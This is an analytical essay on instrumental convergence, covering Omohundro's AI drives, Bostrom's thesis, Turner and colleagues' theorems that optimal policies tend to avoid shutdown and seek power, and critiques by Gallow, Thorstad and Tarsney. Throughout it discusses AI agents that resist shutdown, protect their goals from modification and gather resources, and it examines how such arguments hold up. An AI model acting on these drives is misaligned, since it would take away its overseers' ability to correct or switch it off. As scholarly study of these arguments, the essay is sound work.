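# When instrumental convergence holds: environments, goals and capability

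## What the claim says and how strong it can be

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to pursue the same means. For example, a machine that proves theorems and a machine that makes paperclips would both achieve more with more electricity, and neither would achieve anything after being switched off. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the claim to predict how systems will behave when they do not know the systems' goals, and many arguments that advanced AI could endanger people depend on it.

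In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions for the sake of their results. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it serves a final goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives filing a tax return as an everyday example. People file because the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with their other goals, such as raising children or collecting stamps, and hardly anyone cares about the return itself. We can therefore predict that a stranger will file even if we don't know their goals, as long as they live in a country with a working tax office.

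### Omohundro's drives

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that Bostrom calls pioneering, held that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives". He meant by this "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In Omohundro's summary, such systems tend:

- to model their own operation and improve themselves;
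- to clarify their goals and write them down as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the system wants more;
- to behave approximately as rational economic agents;
- to protect the utility function from modification, and their way of measuring success from corruption;
- to protect themselves from harm;
- to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute presentation of the paper, Omohundro (2009) derives these drives from the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. The robot has reason to improve itself because a better algorithm improves every later game. It also has reason to study itself before changing anything and to protect its current goal, because a modification that shifts the goal even slightly would harm every later game. It has reason to avoid being turned off because it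 can't play chess while it is off. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost any goal, including chess. The drive toward economic rationality arises because inconsistent preferences waste resources and let other agents exploit the agent that has them. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will use up its resources traveling in circles. Bostrom is less sure of this last drive. An agent that doesn't expect to be exploited loses little by leaving some of its inconsistencies alone, and it saves the effort of fixing them.

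Omohundro also named three exceptions to goal protection, which he thought odd and mostly unimportant. An agent's goal might refer to the stored copy of the goal itself. Storing a rarely used part of a large utility function might take more resources than that part is worth. Finally, an agent might deter rivals by adopting a taste for retaliation and letting them see it.

Omohundro's claims in the talk are stronger than the definition. He said that the chess robot will resist being turned off, and that trying to stop such systems from improving themselves is probably hopeless because an intelligent system treats a barrier as a problem to solve. That argument works for a system that already benefits, on balance, from getting past the barrier, but it does not establish that most goals would give a system that net benefit.

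### From usefulness to pursuit

Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people do some instrumentally useful things, such as filing a tax return, without feeling one. His instrumental convergence thesis has become the standard statement of the claim. According to the thesis, attaining any of several instrumental values "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact ("goal-content integrity"), cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources.

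The word "implying" joins two claims. The usefulness claim is that having a certain means would help with most final goals. The pursuit claim is that agents will probably pursue that means, given its drawbacks, its risks and the alternatives. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that the second does not follow from the first, and uses himself as a counterexample. Being a billionaire might well help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it, and because he might fail.

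Gallow finds the same shift in meaning in the common remark that an AI "will be incentivised" to gain power or resources. The phrase can mean that success would benefit the AI, or that it would be rational for the AI to try. People tend to defend the first claim, which is easier to support, and then draw conclusions from the second. He adds that some definitions of "power" make the usefulness claim trivially true. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then it is useful to everybody. But so are birthday candles if they cost nothing, and nobody expects superintelligent machines to hoard them.

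Bostrom acknowledges that knowledge, technology and resources are not always worth pursuing. An agent may prefer less knowledge when knowledge takes time and storage, as the sea squirt does when it settles on a rock and digests part of its brain. He also notes that an agent that cares little about the distant future has weak reasons to invest in technology, and that a latecomer may find that its competitors have already taken the resources. His strongest conclusions concern a single superintelligence that has no rivals and can gather more resources with very little effort. Gallow's objection therefore applies more to the one-sentence thesis than to the paper around it, and most to people who quote that sentence without the conditions.

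Some people Gallow has talked to reply that costs shrink as intelligence grows, so a superintelligence would use means that people don't bother with. He answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the costs low has already assumed something about the agent's desires. His answer seems only partly right. Whether an hour of delay matters depends on what the agent wants, but how many hours a project takes and how often it fails depend largely on ability, though how much greater ability would reduce them is a separate question.

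David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws the same distinction between usefulness and pursuit, then adds a third, much stronger claim, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit. It says that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue some such means to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments that AI threatens human existence depend on this claim. Most people pursue money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Even fewer seek to rule the world, both because they expect to fail and because most people find the prospect unappealing.

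Bostrom argues for something close to the catastrophic claim. He writes that an agent whose only goal is to calculate more decimals of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats to itself, and that humans may be threats and are certainly made of usable matter. Thorstad's example of the bank robber who never robs shows that the step from "some" to "catastrophically much" needs a separate argument, but he does not show that artificial agents would share the robber's scruples. Bostrom's companion orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, intelligence alone will not give artificial agents those scruples.

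### The vocabulary of decisions

To make general claims about which means are worth pursuing, theorists need a model of the agent's situation, usually a Markov decision process. It consists of the world's possible states, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a numerical reward that the agent collects along the way. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state it may reach. A discount rate sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.

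The expected utility of a policy is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of all the courses events might take under it. In a Markov decision process, the utility of a course is usually the sum of its rewards, each discounted for delay. In this theory, an ideally rational agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility.

Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. To use some invented numbers, suppose the agent can leave at once in an old van, which arrives after an hour with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks down permanently. Or it can first work for ten hours to pay for a new van, which is certain to arrive an hour after that. The agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering the milk and no other reward.

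| Discount rate | Set out at once | Earn the new van first |
|---|---|---|
| 10% an hour | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31 |
| 0.1% an hour | 0.9 × 0.999 ≈ 0.90 | 0.999¹¹ ≈ 0.99 |

The milk, the vans and the road are the same in both rows. The new van would make delivery more likely in each, so the usefulness claim holds in both. But the impatient agent should ignore the new van, while the patient one should earn it.

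Instrumental convergence is a claim about many goals at once, so listing goals that favour one act or another can't settle it. Gallow proves that whenever two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each. Testing the claim requires a goal distribution, which is the set of goals an agent might have, with a probability for each. Gallow represents a goal as a function that gives a number to every way the world could be, spreads probability over all such functions, and asks which act an ideally rational agent would then choose. He deliberately sets a low bar for convergence. With n acts to choose from, an act counts as convergent if the agent's chance of choosing it is better than 1 in n, so a 30% chance is enough when there are four acts.

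### The best plan for most goals

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, sets a much stricter standard in *Instrumental convergence*, an entry on the reference website Arbital. The entry divides all the policies an agent could follow into two classes, X and not-X. For example, X might contain every policy that involves gathering more matter and energy, and not-X all the others. X is a convergent strategy if, for most possible final goals, the best policy is in X. In symbols, for most utility functions U, the policy π that maximises E[U | π], the expected utility given that policy, lies in X.

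Yudkowsky applies the claim to four superintelligences: one makes paperclips, one makes diamonds, one wants to keep a button pressed for as long as possible, and one wants a civilisation of happy beings spread across the galaxies. Their plans would differ in almost every detail, but he expects all four to gather matter and energy. Even the one with the button would want fortresses around it and stores of energy for repairs, since each extra star it uses makes the button slightly more likely to stay pressed.

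"Most goals" still needs a definition. Yudkowsky suggests taking every program between 20 and 1,000 bits long in some simple programming language and keeping those that can serve as utility functions, which requires that they rate an outcome in realistic time and that an agent can practically search for plans that score well. If at least 90% of them seem to have their best findable policy in a set of policies X, he calls X instrumentally convergent. He says that the 90% is arbitrary, and the word "seem" means that the test relies on intuitive judgement rather than an actual count. A threshold of 60% or 99% might give a different list of convergent strategies. Different thresholds can also make people appear to disagree when they agree on the facts. If 55% of goals favour one of two options, for example, that option is convergent by Gallow's standard but not by Yudkowsky's.

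This formulation accounts for Gallow's case of the would-be billionaire. A policy is best only if it beats every alternative, including doing nothing, once its downsides are counted, so getting rich would have to beat everything else he could do with his life. The formulation leaves open whether a claim about possible goals applies to actual agents. A result about a share of all short programs applies to the agents people build only if those agents' goals resemble the sample and the agents plan well enough to find near-best policies. An agent may seek computing power because it understands that it is a program that does better with more of it. Yudkowsky also allows for a route without that understanding, in which programmers add computing power, the system achieves its goals better, and this reinforces related policies, which the system then repeats.

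Yudkowsky attaches several caveats to the claim. Convergence holds by default or for most goals, so there can be exceptions. Someone who treasures a particular oak will not fell it for timber, however many other possible goals felling it would serve. Thorstad's reluctant bank robber is a similar case, because his scruples are among the things he wants and so change which plan is best for him. Agents follow a convergent strategy only while it serves their goals. A strong chess program looks protective of its pawns as long as protecting them leads toward checkmate, but it gives one up when a sacrifice leads there faster. Similarly, a paperclip maker would not tear down a working paperclip factory for the metal. Agents also need not want the means for their own sake. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, but nobody concludes that passengers have an urge to buy tickets. A single episode in which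 a system gives up or grabs a resource is therefore weak evidence about whether convergence holds.

The claim concerns the whole space of possible agents. It also doesn't predict what any laboratory will build. Engineers might try to make an agent with a limited task and a penalty on side effects, which would take only the few resources it needed, and they might succeed. Yudkowsky argues that they would have to do this on purpose, and that a failed attempt would leave them with the default. This is close to Omohundro's "unless explicitly counteracted", but without the talk's suggestion that counteracting is hopeless.

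Instrumental convergence can mean that a particular means would help agents achieve their goals, that agents will probably pursue it, or that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity. These are separate claims, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. For which environments, goals and agents does each claim hold?

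## How the environment decides which actions most goals favour

Some actions are better for most goals simply because of where they lead. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) work out conditions under which this happens. They take a Markov decision process without its rewards, leaving only the states, actions and transition probabilities, and ask which actions would be optimal under most reward functions.

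### Two doors

In an invented example, an agent stands in a room with two doors. The left door leads to shutdown, which the agent can never leave. The right door leads to a hub, and from there the agent must move at once to a workshop, a library or a garden, where it stays for good. Each of the six states has a reward, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Drawing each reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, including the one for shutdown, gives a distribution over goals.

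If the agent is very patient, the rewards it collects on the way hardly matter. Its best plan is to go to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. All four are equally likely to have it, so the left door is best for 1/4 of goals and the right door for 3/4.

Most goals favour the right door because three end states lie behind it and only one, shutdown, lies behind the left. The set-up doesn't penalise shutdown. Its reward is drawn in the same way as those of the other end states, and it is the best end state for 1/4 of goals, the same share as the garden.

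Turner and colleagues write γ for the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The discount rate of 10% an hour in the milk example corresponds to a γ of 0.9, and a γ near 1 describes a patient agent. On a common scale, the left door is worth shutdown's reward, and the right door is worth (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the best reward among the three rooms. The best of n uniform draws averages n/(n + 1), so the right door is worth (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4 on average. Since shutdown's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, that average is also the share of goals that favour the right door. It is about 75% when γ is 0.99 and 62.5% when γ is 0.5. When γ is 0, the agent cares only about the next step, and half the goals favour each door.

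### Visit distributions and copies

Generalising beyond one example requires a way to list everything an agent could do from a given state. If an agent starts in state s and follows a policy for ever, its visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state, counting a visit t steps from now as γ^t of a visit. Turner and colleagues write F(s) for the set of all visit distributions that the agent can produce from s. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of these discounted visits multiplied by the state's reward.

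With a γ of 0.99, an agent in shutdown has only one visit distribution, which is 100 discounted visits to shutdown. An agent in the hub has three, each with one visit to the hub and 99 discounted visits to one of the rooms.

Some visit distributions are never strictly optimal, whatever the reward function. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states, alternating between them is never strictly better than staying in the better one. The theorems exclude these dominated distributions.

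One set contains a copy of another if swapping the labels on some pairs of states turns everything in the smaller set into something in the larger one. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can enter a left-hand or a right-hand area, each with an entrance, an upper state and a lower state. On the left the agent can stay in the lower state but can only pass through the upper one, while on the right it can stay in either. Swapping the label of each left-hand state with that of its right-hand counterpart turns everything the agent can do on the left into something it can do on the right. The agent has strictly more options on the right because it can also stay in the upper state there.

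This test is strict because the copy must match step by step. The hub fails it when compared with shutdown, since the agent reaches shutdown in one step but needs two to reach the workshop. A separate theorem, described below, covers that case.

### Measuring option power

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which can be called option power. It need not involve power over people. Their measure, which they write as POWER, is:

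POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Each part of the formula has a purpose:

- V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward that an ideal planner would collect from state s, given a particular reward function.
- E takes the average over the goal distribution, so that a state scores well if it suits many goals or suits some of them very well.
- The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does.
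- The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the result finite. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1. The weights on later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by the inverse gives an average reward per step.

In the example, shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, and the hub has a POWER of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. Both values hold for every γ between 0 and 1, because the formula excludes the reward for the starting state and each agent then spends all its time in one end state.

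In a deterministic world, an older measure called empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach within a set number of steps. Turner and colleagues compare two small environments that score the same on empowerment. In the first, an agent that collects an early reward has to give up a later one, while in the second the choices are independent and it can have both. POWER is higher in the second environment for most goal distributions, which fits the idea that the agent can achieve more there.

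POWER is a version of the usefulness claim, since it measures how useful a state would be to an agent across many goals. It doesn't predict what the agent will do with its options. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek POWER to benefit humanity or save the whales.

### What "most" counts

POWER depends on the goal distribution. If we were certain that the agent wanted only to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore look for results that hold, in some sense, whatever distribution we start with.

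They do this by reassigning a reward function's values among the states in every possible way. The resulting collection of reward functions is called its orbit. If the six states in the example have six different rewards, the orbit has 720 members. For an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, shutdown is best in 180 of them and the right door in 540.

If shutdown is strictly best for a goal, exchanging the rewards of shutdown and the workshop gives a new goal for which the workshop is strictly best, so the new goal favours the right door. Different goals remain different after this exchange, so at least as many members of the orbit favour the right door as the left. Exchanging shutdown's reward with the library's or the garden's instead gives two further goals that favour the right door, which explains the ratio of three to one.

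In the paper, a comparison holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it as satisfy its reverse. The same definition applies to goal distributions, whose orbits come from permuting the states in the same way. This is weaker than the usual meaning of "most", because an even split passes and ties don't count against it. Suppose a goal gives a reward of 1 to shutdown and 0 to every other state. Its orbit has six members, each rewarding a different state. One favours the left door and three favour the right. The other two, which reward only the starting room or only the hub, favour neither door because the agent can't stay in either place.

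Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), reports a lower bound on the strength of the tendency, which rises with the amount of power at stake. The example follows the same pattern, since n/(n + 1) of goals favour the right door when there are n rooms behind the hub. Choosing that door becomes convergent at two rooms by Gallow's standard and at nine by Yudkowsky's 90% threshold.

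The permutations of a goal are not all equally likely in practice. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that designers usually try to specify good rewards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) says the theorem describes tendencies across the space of goals, not any fixed agent. Thorstad gives an example in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. If he could also blackmail or murder her, many more permutations of his values would favour crime, but his chance of becoming a criminal would hardly change.

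### From more options to the best action

If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most goal distributions and every γ. A similar result covers actions. Suppose one action opens a set of visit distributions that contains a copy of the set another action opens, and the agent can reach the states beyond each action only by taking it. Then the action with the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal, for most goal distributions and every γ. If the larger set has an extra option that is uniquely best for some goal, the reverse statements fail.

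Turner and colleagues don't need the step-by-step matching for an agent that maximises average reward, because only the agent's long-run pattern matters, meaning the state where it settles or the cycle it repeats. Roughly, if one collection of long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and the two share no states, then for most reward functions, ending up in the larger collection is at least as good as ending up in the smaller one. The theorem applies to the two doors because {workshop, library, garden} contains a copy of {shutdown}.

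An agent of this kind therefore tends not to end up in any particular state where it could stay for ever, as long as it has at least two other such states to choose from. Under most goals, a robot would not idle for ever in the exact centre of a room, but it may still pass through the centre on its way elsewhere. It can't pass through shutdown in this way, so if its best end state is anywhere else, it has to avoid shutdown completely.

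Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man, which ends when a ghost catches the player. They keep the rules of movement and discard the score. When the player is about to run into a ghost, it can still reach thousands of long-run patterns if it turns away, but only the "game over" screen if it doesn't. Most reward functions therefore favour turning away, although few of them resemble the real score.

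Most goals can favour one action even when another would give the agent more option power. *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* gives the example of a student choosing between college, which leads to one of two careers, and trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school keeps all three careers open, but if each career is equally likely to be the best one, two students in three should go straight to college, because trade school would only delay them.

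Turner and colleagues construct a small environment with the same feature. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and is optimal for 1/3 of goals, while the alternative leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for 2/3 of goals. The extra option would be worth something on average, but getting it is a detour for most goals. The gap between the usefulness claim and the pursuit claim therefore exists even for perfectly rational agents in tiny worlds.

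The theorems apply to finite, fully observable environments and agents that plan perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the argument to decision-makers that are not optimal. The claim that patient agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others is only a conjecture in the 2021 paper. Turner later became much more doubtful that this work applies to real systems. In a note added in May 2023 to *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, he wrote that the essay was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because reward functions are not goals and real systems do not follow optimal policies.

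### The Dreamland objection

Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with a large network of states, which he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. Each state corresponds to some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

In the two-door example, suppose the left door now leads to nine end states, in each of which the agent counts a different flock. (In Thorstad's version the agent could also move between the flocks, but a patient agent would settle on the best one anyway.) All the rewards are still drawn independently. Nine of the twelve end states are now behind the left door, so 3/4 of goals favour walking into Dreamland. Dreamland's POWER is 9/10, compared with 3/4 for the hub, even though an agent in Dreamland can't affect anything outside it.

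Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. If they accept the result, designers can easily remove the danger by building a Dreamland and telling their agents about it. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the nine flocks are much the same and value them alike, they give up the kind of counting that supported the original conclusion. Under that counting, most goals disfavoured shutdown because it was a single state. If replacing it with nine states makes no difference to the agent, the number of states was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

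| Behind the left door | POWER there | Share of goals favouring the left door |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Nine flocks with independent rewards | 9/10 | 3/4 |
| Nine flocks that always share one reward | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Part of the answer is that an agent's sensors and actions, together with the way the world responds, determine which situations it can tell apart, so theorists can't count states however they like. The claim that Pac-Man's "game over" screen is really a billion different states, for example, can be checked against the software. If the agent did see a billion different screens, and its goal could reward each one separately, most such goals would favour dying at once. So the theorem gives the correct answer about Dreamland for the goals it counts. But this defence doesn't rule out the designers' easy fix.

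A better reply is to count only the differences between outcomes that affect reward. People usually specify rewards in terms of features of the world, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. A goal about furniture, books or vegetables would distinguish between the workshop, the library and the garden, but would give all nine flocks the same reward. Suppose that a fraction q of goals treats the flocks as nine independent outcomes and the rest treat them as one. The left door is then best for 3/4 of the first group and 1/4 of the rest, or 1/4 + q/2 of all goals. Dreamland is therefore best for most goals only if more than half of them distinguish between flocks of imaginary sheep. That seems unlikely for goals that people would have reason to give a machine.

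On this view, under most goals an agent would avoid both Dreamland and shutdown because its goal concerns things elsewhere. The reply accepts Thorstad's charge that counting states does not settle the matter, but it adds an assumption about what agents want to a theorem that was attractive because it seemed to need almost none. Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against the idea that an environment's layout alone is enough to make agents resist shutdown. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that agents whose goals concern the outside world will mostly prefer to stay in it.

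The easy fix would also create a practical problem. In the example, an agent with independent rewards for the flocks walks through the left door as soon as it can, without waiting for an operator to open it. Dreamland would therefore be a poor off switch for a machine that has work to do.

### Which environments have the right structure

The two-door result depends on the agent being unable to reverse its choice. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99. So if the agent could return from shutdown to the starting room in one step whenever it chose, a patient agent would lose almost nothing by shutting down. A pause that only its operators can end falls somewhere between that case and permanent shutdown, depending on how likely they are to end it.

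Turner and colleagues suggest that irreversible choices are fairly common. They give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes every future in which it is whole, so optimal policies tend not to break it straight away. But a robot whose goal doesn't involve the vase may knock it over if it is in the way.

In these models, most goals favour acquiring a resource early only if it is scarce. A Markov decision process does not represent money or energy separately, so a resource appears only as a difference between what the agent can reach with it and without it. Suppose the agent needs a battery to get from the hub to any of the three rooms. If the only battery is in the starting room, and an agent without one ends up in shutdown, then 3/4 of goals favour picking it up. If another battery is freely available in the hub, picking one up early opens no new options, although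 every plan that leads to a room still uses one. Similarly, people need air for nearly everything they do, but most never store any. Even a scarce resource can take too long to get. If the garden closed while the agent was fetching the battery, goals that favoured the garden would no longer favour fetching it, much as trade school is a detour for most students.

Finally, how much the agent can do later must depend on what it does now. If an agent chooses one of four envelopes and the episode ends, each envelope is best for 1/4 of goals, so none is convergent. Adding steps does not necessarily change this. Suppose an agent writes a string of ten symbols, each A or B, and the state is the string so far. Of the 1,024 complete strings, 512 begin with each symbol. Whatever the agent writes first, it has the same number of options afterwards, so neither symbol is convergent. All partial strings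 of a given length have the same POWER. Defining a goal over whole histories can turn any environment into a tree of this kind.

Small changes to the rules bring the effect back. If the agent may also write a third symbol that ends the string, writing it at the start leaves only one outcome, so most goals favour writing something else. The same applies to a chatbot. If all that matters is the text in its log, and it can always write the next line, no line leaves it more options than another. If a reader may respond to the text by switching the system off or giving it access to a bank account, some lines leave it far more options than others. The program may be identical in both cases, so to tell whether convergence holds in an environment, we need to know how the agent's actions affect its later options. Knowing that the environment is complex or contains people is not enough.

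Many environments fall between these extremes. Turner and colleagues expect their theorem to apply to many training environments, because these tend to be regular. For example, a building with three similar rooms offers three similar sets of long-run patterns. Irregular randomness can break this similarity, so that neither of two actions makes available a set of patterns that contains a copy of the other's. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which uses decision trees instead of Markov decision processes, reaches the related conclusion that in many situations an agent's options cannot be ranked by power. In those situations, knowing that power is a convergent goal does not help predict which option the agent will choose.

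## Which goals are counted

There are infinitely many possible goals, so the claim that most of them favour an action has no definite meaning without a probability distribution over goals. In the two-door example, when every state had its own independent reward, 3/4 of a very patient agent's possible goals favoured the right door, which leads to three rooms, over shutdown. Other distributions give different shares in the same building.

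| What the goals reward | Share favouring the right door |
|---|---|
| Each state separately, with independent rewards | 3/4 |
| Only being on or being off, with either equally likely to be better | 1/2 |
| Furniture, books and vegetables, each equally likely to count for or against | 7/8 |
| Furniture, books and vegetables, each always counting in favour | 1 |

In the last two rows, each room supplies one of the three goods, while an agent in shutdown gets no goods and a reward of 0. Shutdown is then best only for an agent that dislikes all three goods. If the signs are independent, the probability of this is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

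These two rows are closest to the way people usually specify rewards, and they show a limit of the argument from permutations. To apply that argument to a restricted set of goals, we need every exchange it uses to produce another goal in the set. Here a goal is three weights, one for each good. If all three are negative, the goal favours shutdown, and exchanging the weights on furniture and books only gives another goal that favours shutdown. The result therefore depends on how often weights are negative, which we can't work out from the layout of the building. Even an agent that dislikes every good may need trucks and time if it starts with a full warehouse and wants an empty one.

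### Permutations and programs

Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a single distribution by considering each goal together with all its permutations. Yudkowsky, in his Arbital entry, instead counts programs of between 20 and 1,000 bits. The two sets of goals hardly overlap.

Suppose an environment has a million states, and a goal gives a reward of 1 to the half in which a certain lamp is lit and 0 to the rest. The orbit of this goal has more than 2^999,900 members. There are fewer than 2^1,001 programs of up to 1,000 bits, so almost none of the members can appear in Yudkowsky's count. A program for the lamp goal can be short because it only has to check the lamp. Most permutations of the goal follow no pattern, so a program for one of them would have to contain something close to a list of the rewarded states.

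Counting programs also gives simple goals much more weight than complicated ones. If the language allows comments or other unused text, a goal that needs 100 bits fits into a 1,000-bit program in roughly 2^900 ways, while one that needs 200 bits fits in roughly 2^800 ways. Yudkowsky gives the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors, which would be an exception to convergence on superconducting cables. Its goal needs an extra clause, so it gets less weight than plain paperclip-making. He similarly expects few utility functions written in a simple language to combine a penalty on side effects with a task that bounded effort can finish.

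This seems a better model of goals that people might write down than a count of permutations, but it depends on the vocabulary. A goal about being switched off takes a shorter program if the language has a short word for "switched off" than if the program has to describe that condition in terms of voltages. Yudkowsky does not specify the programming language or the language in which the programs describe outcomes.

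### A random agent

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. His agents face finite decision trees, in which choices and chance events lead to one of at least three final outcomes. A goal gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, whereas the reward functions in the previous section add up rewards along the way.

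Tarsney thinks that ignorance justifies three assumptions about the goal distribution:

- **Symmetry:** if we exchange the utilities of any outcomes, the resulting goal is exactly as likely as the original.
- **Regularity:** every region of possible goals with a non-zero volume has some probability, so the distribution excludes nothing in advance.
- **Non-uniformity:** goals that value all outcomes equally have probability zero, since a system with no preferences hardly counts as an agent.

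A random agent, in his sense, maximises expected utility, chooses at random when options tie, and has a goal drawn from any distribution that meets the three conditions. He doesn't assume that the utilities are independent or spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Symmetry is the most demanding of the three assumptions. Of the four distributions in the table above, only the one with independent rewards for each state satisfies it. Counting programs doesn't satisfy it either, because it gives a simple goal more weight than a scrambled version of it. People who know a goal came from a human designer are not ignorant in Tarsney's sense, so they may have reason to reject symmetry.

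Tarsney ranks situations by a kind of power and asks how reliably a random agent chooses the higher-ranked of two. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher with probability 1. Each condition must hold for every goal distribution that meets the three assumptions. For two options, strict convergence resembles the standard Gallow applies to his own distribution of random desires. A probability of 50.1% would meet the strict condition, so such a ranking could still be of little use for prediction.

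### Four orderings of option power

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. From any point in a decision tree, an agent can bring about a set of lotteries, including the mixtures it gets by choosing between strategies at random. Tarsney proposes four ways in which one such set, A, can represent more power than another, B.

| Ordering | A ranks above B if | Kind of convergence |
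|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A contains all of B's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| Interiority | All of B lies inside A, away from A's boundary | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A contains a copy of B with the outcomes relabelled, and at least one more lottery | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | A relabelled copy of B lies inside A, away from A's boundary | Strict |

As an example of inclusion, suppose B lets an agent choose tea or coffee, while A lets it choose tea, coffee or juice. If juice is its favourite, the agent chooses A. Otherwise A and B are equally good, and it picks one at random. If each drink is equally likely to be the favourite and ties between drinks have probability zero, the agent chooses A with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3.

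Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that an agent is more likely to choose A than B if A contains every lottery in B and at least one more. No agent strictly prefers B, because it can do anything in A that it could have done in B. Since B contains all mixtures of its lotteries, it is convex, and a flat surface can separate it from the extra lottery. The direction perpendicular to that surface gives a utility function that rates the extra lottery above everything in B. Slightly different utility functions do so too, and regularity gives this group of functions nonzero probability. Agents with these goals choose A, which makes A more likely overall.

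Interiority gives a stronger result. Suppose B gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3, while A gives each of them 30% and lets the agent add the remaining 10 percentage points to whichever it likes. An agent that adds them to its favourite outcome gains, compared with B, a tenth of the difference between its highest and average utilities. This gain is positive unless the agent values all outcomes equally.

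The proof of Proposition 2 uses the same idea. If the best lottery in B lies inside A, the agent can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one without leaving A. Every agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains from this, so a random agent chooses A with probability 1.

Proposition 2 implies that every random agent in the example will accept some risk to get A, but how much depends on its goal. Suppose that choosing A carries some risk of the agent's worst outcome, which has a utility of 0. If the agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the rest 0, B is worth 1/3 and A is worth 0.4, so it will accept a risk of up to 1/6. If it gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the rest 0, B is worth 2/3 and A is worth 0.7, so it will accept a risk of only up to 1/21. The result therefore supports the pursuit claim only when the risk of pursuing power is low enough.

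The other two orderings allow relabelling. For example, suppose B is a single lottery that gives three outcomes chances of 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. A offers a choice between two lotteries, with chances of 2/6, 3/6, 1/6 and 1/6, 4/6, 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns B into the first lottery in A, so A has more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers the first outcome to the second chooses B, an agent with the opposite preference chooses A, and the two preferences are equally likely. A's second lottery benefits only agents that would have chosen A anyway. Proposition 3 therefore guarantees only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose A as B.

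Permuted interiority restores strict convergence. By symmetry, an agent is as likely to prefer B to its relabelled copy as it is to prefer the copy to B. Because A extends beyond the copy in every direction, an agent that is indifferent between B and the copy strictly prefers A to B, and so do some agents that like B slightly more than the copy. These agents make a preference for A strictly more likely than a preference for B, which is the main idea in the proof of Proposition 4.

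In Proposition 4, Tarsney also claims that the convergence is not absolute. His counterexample doesn't quite work, because the option meant to be stronger offers only mixtures of two outcomes, which form a line segment with no interior by his definition. The claim is still correct. Suppose option A gives three outcomes probabilities of 55%, 15% and 15% and lets the agent divide the remaining 15 percentage points among them however it likes, while option B gives them 20%, 60% and 20%. A contains a relabelled copy of B in its interior. But an agent that wants only the second outcome chooses B, where the probability of that outcome is 60%, compared with at most 30% in A.

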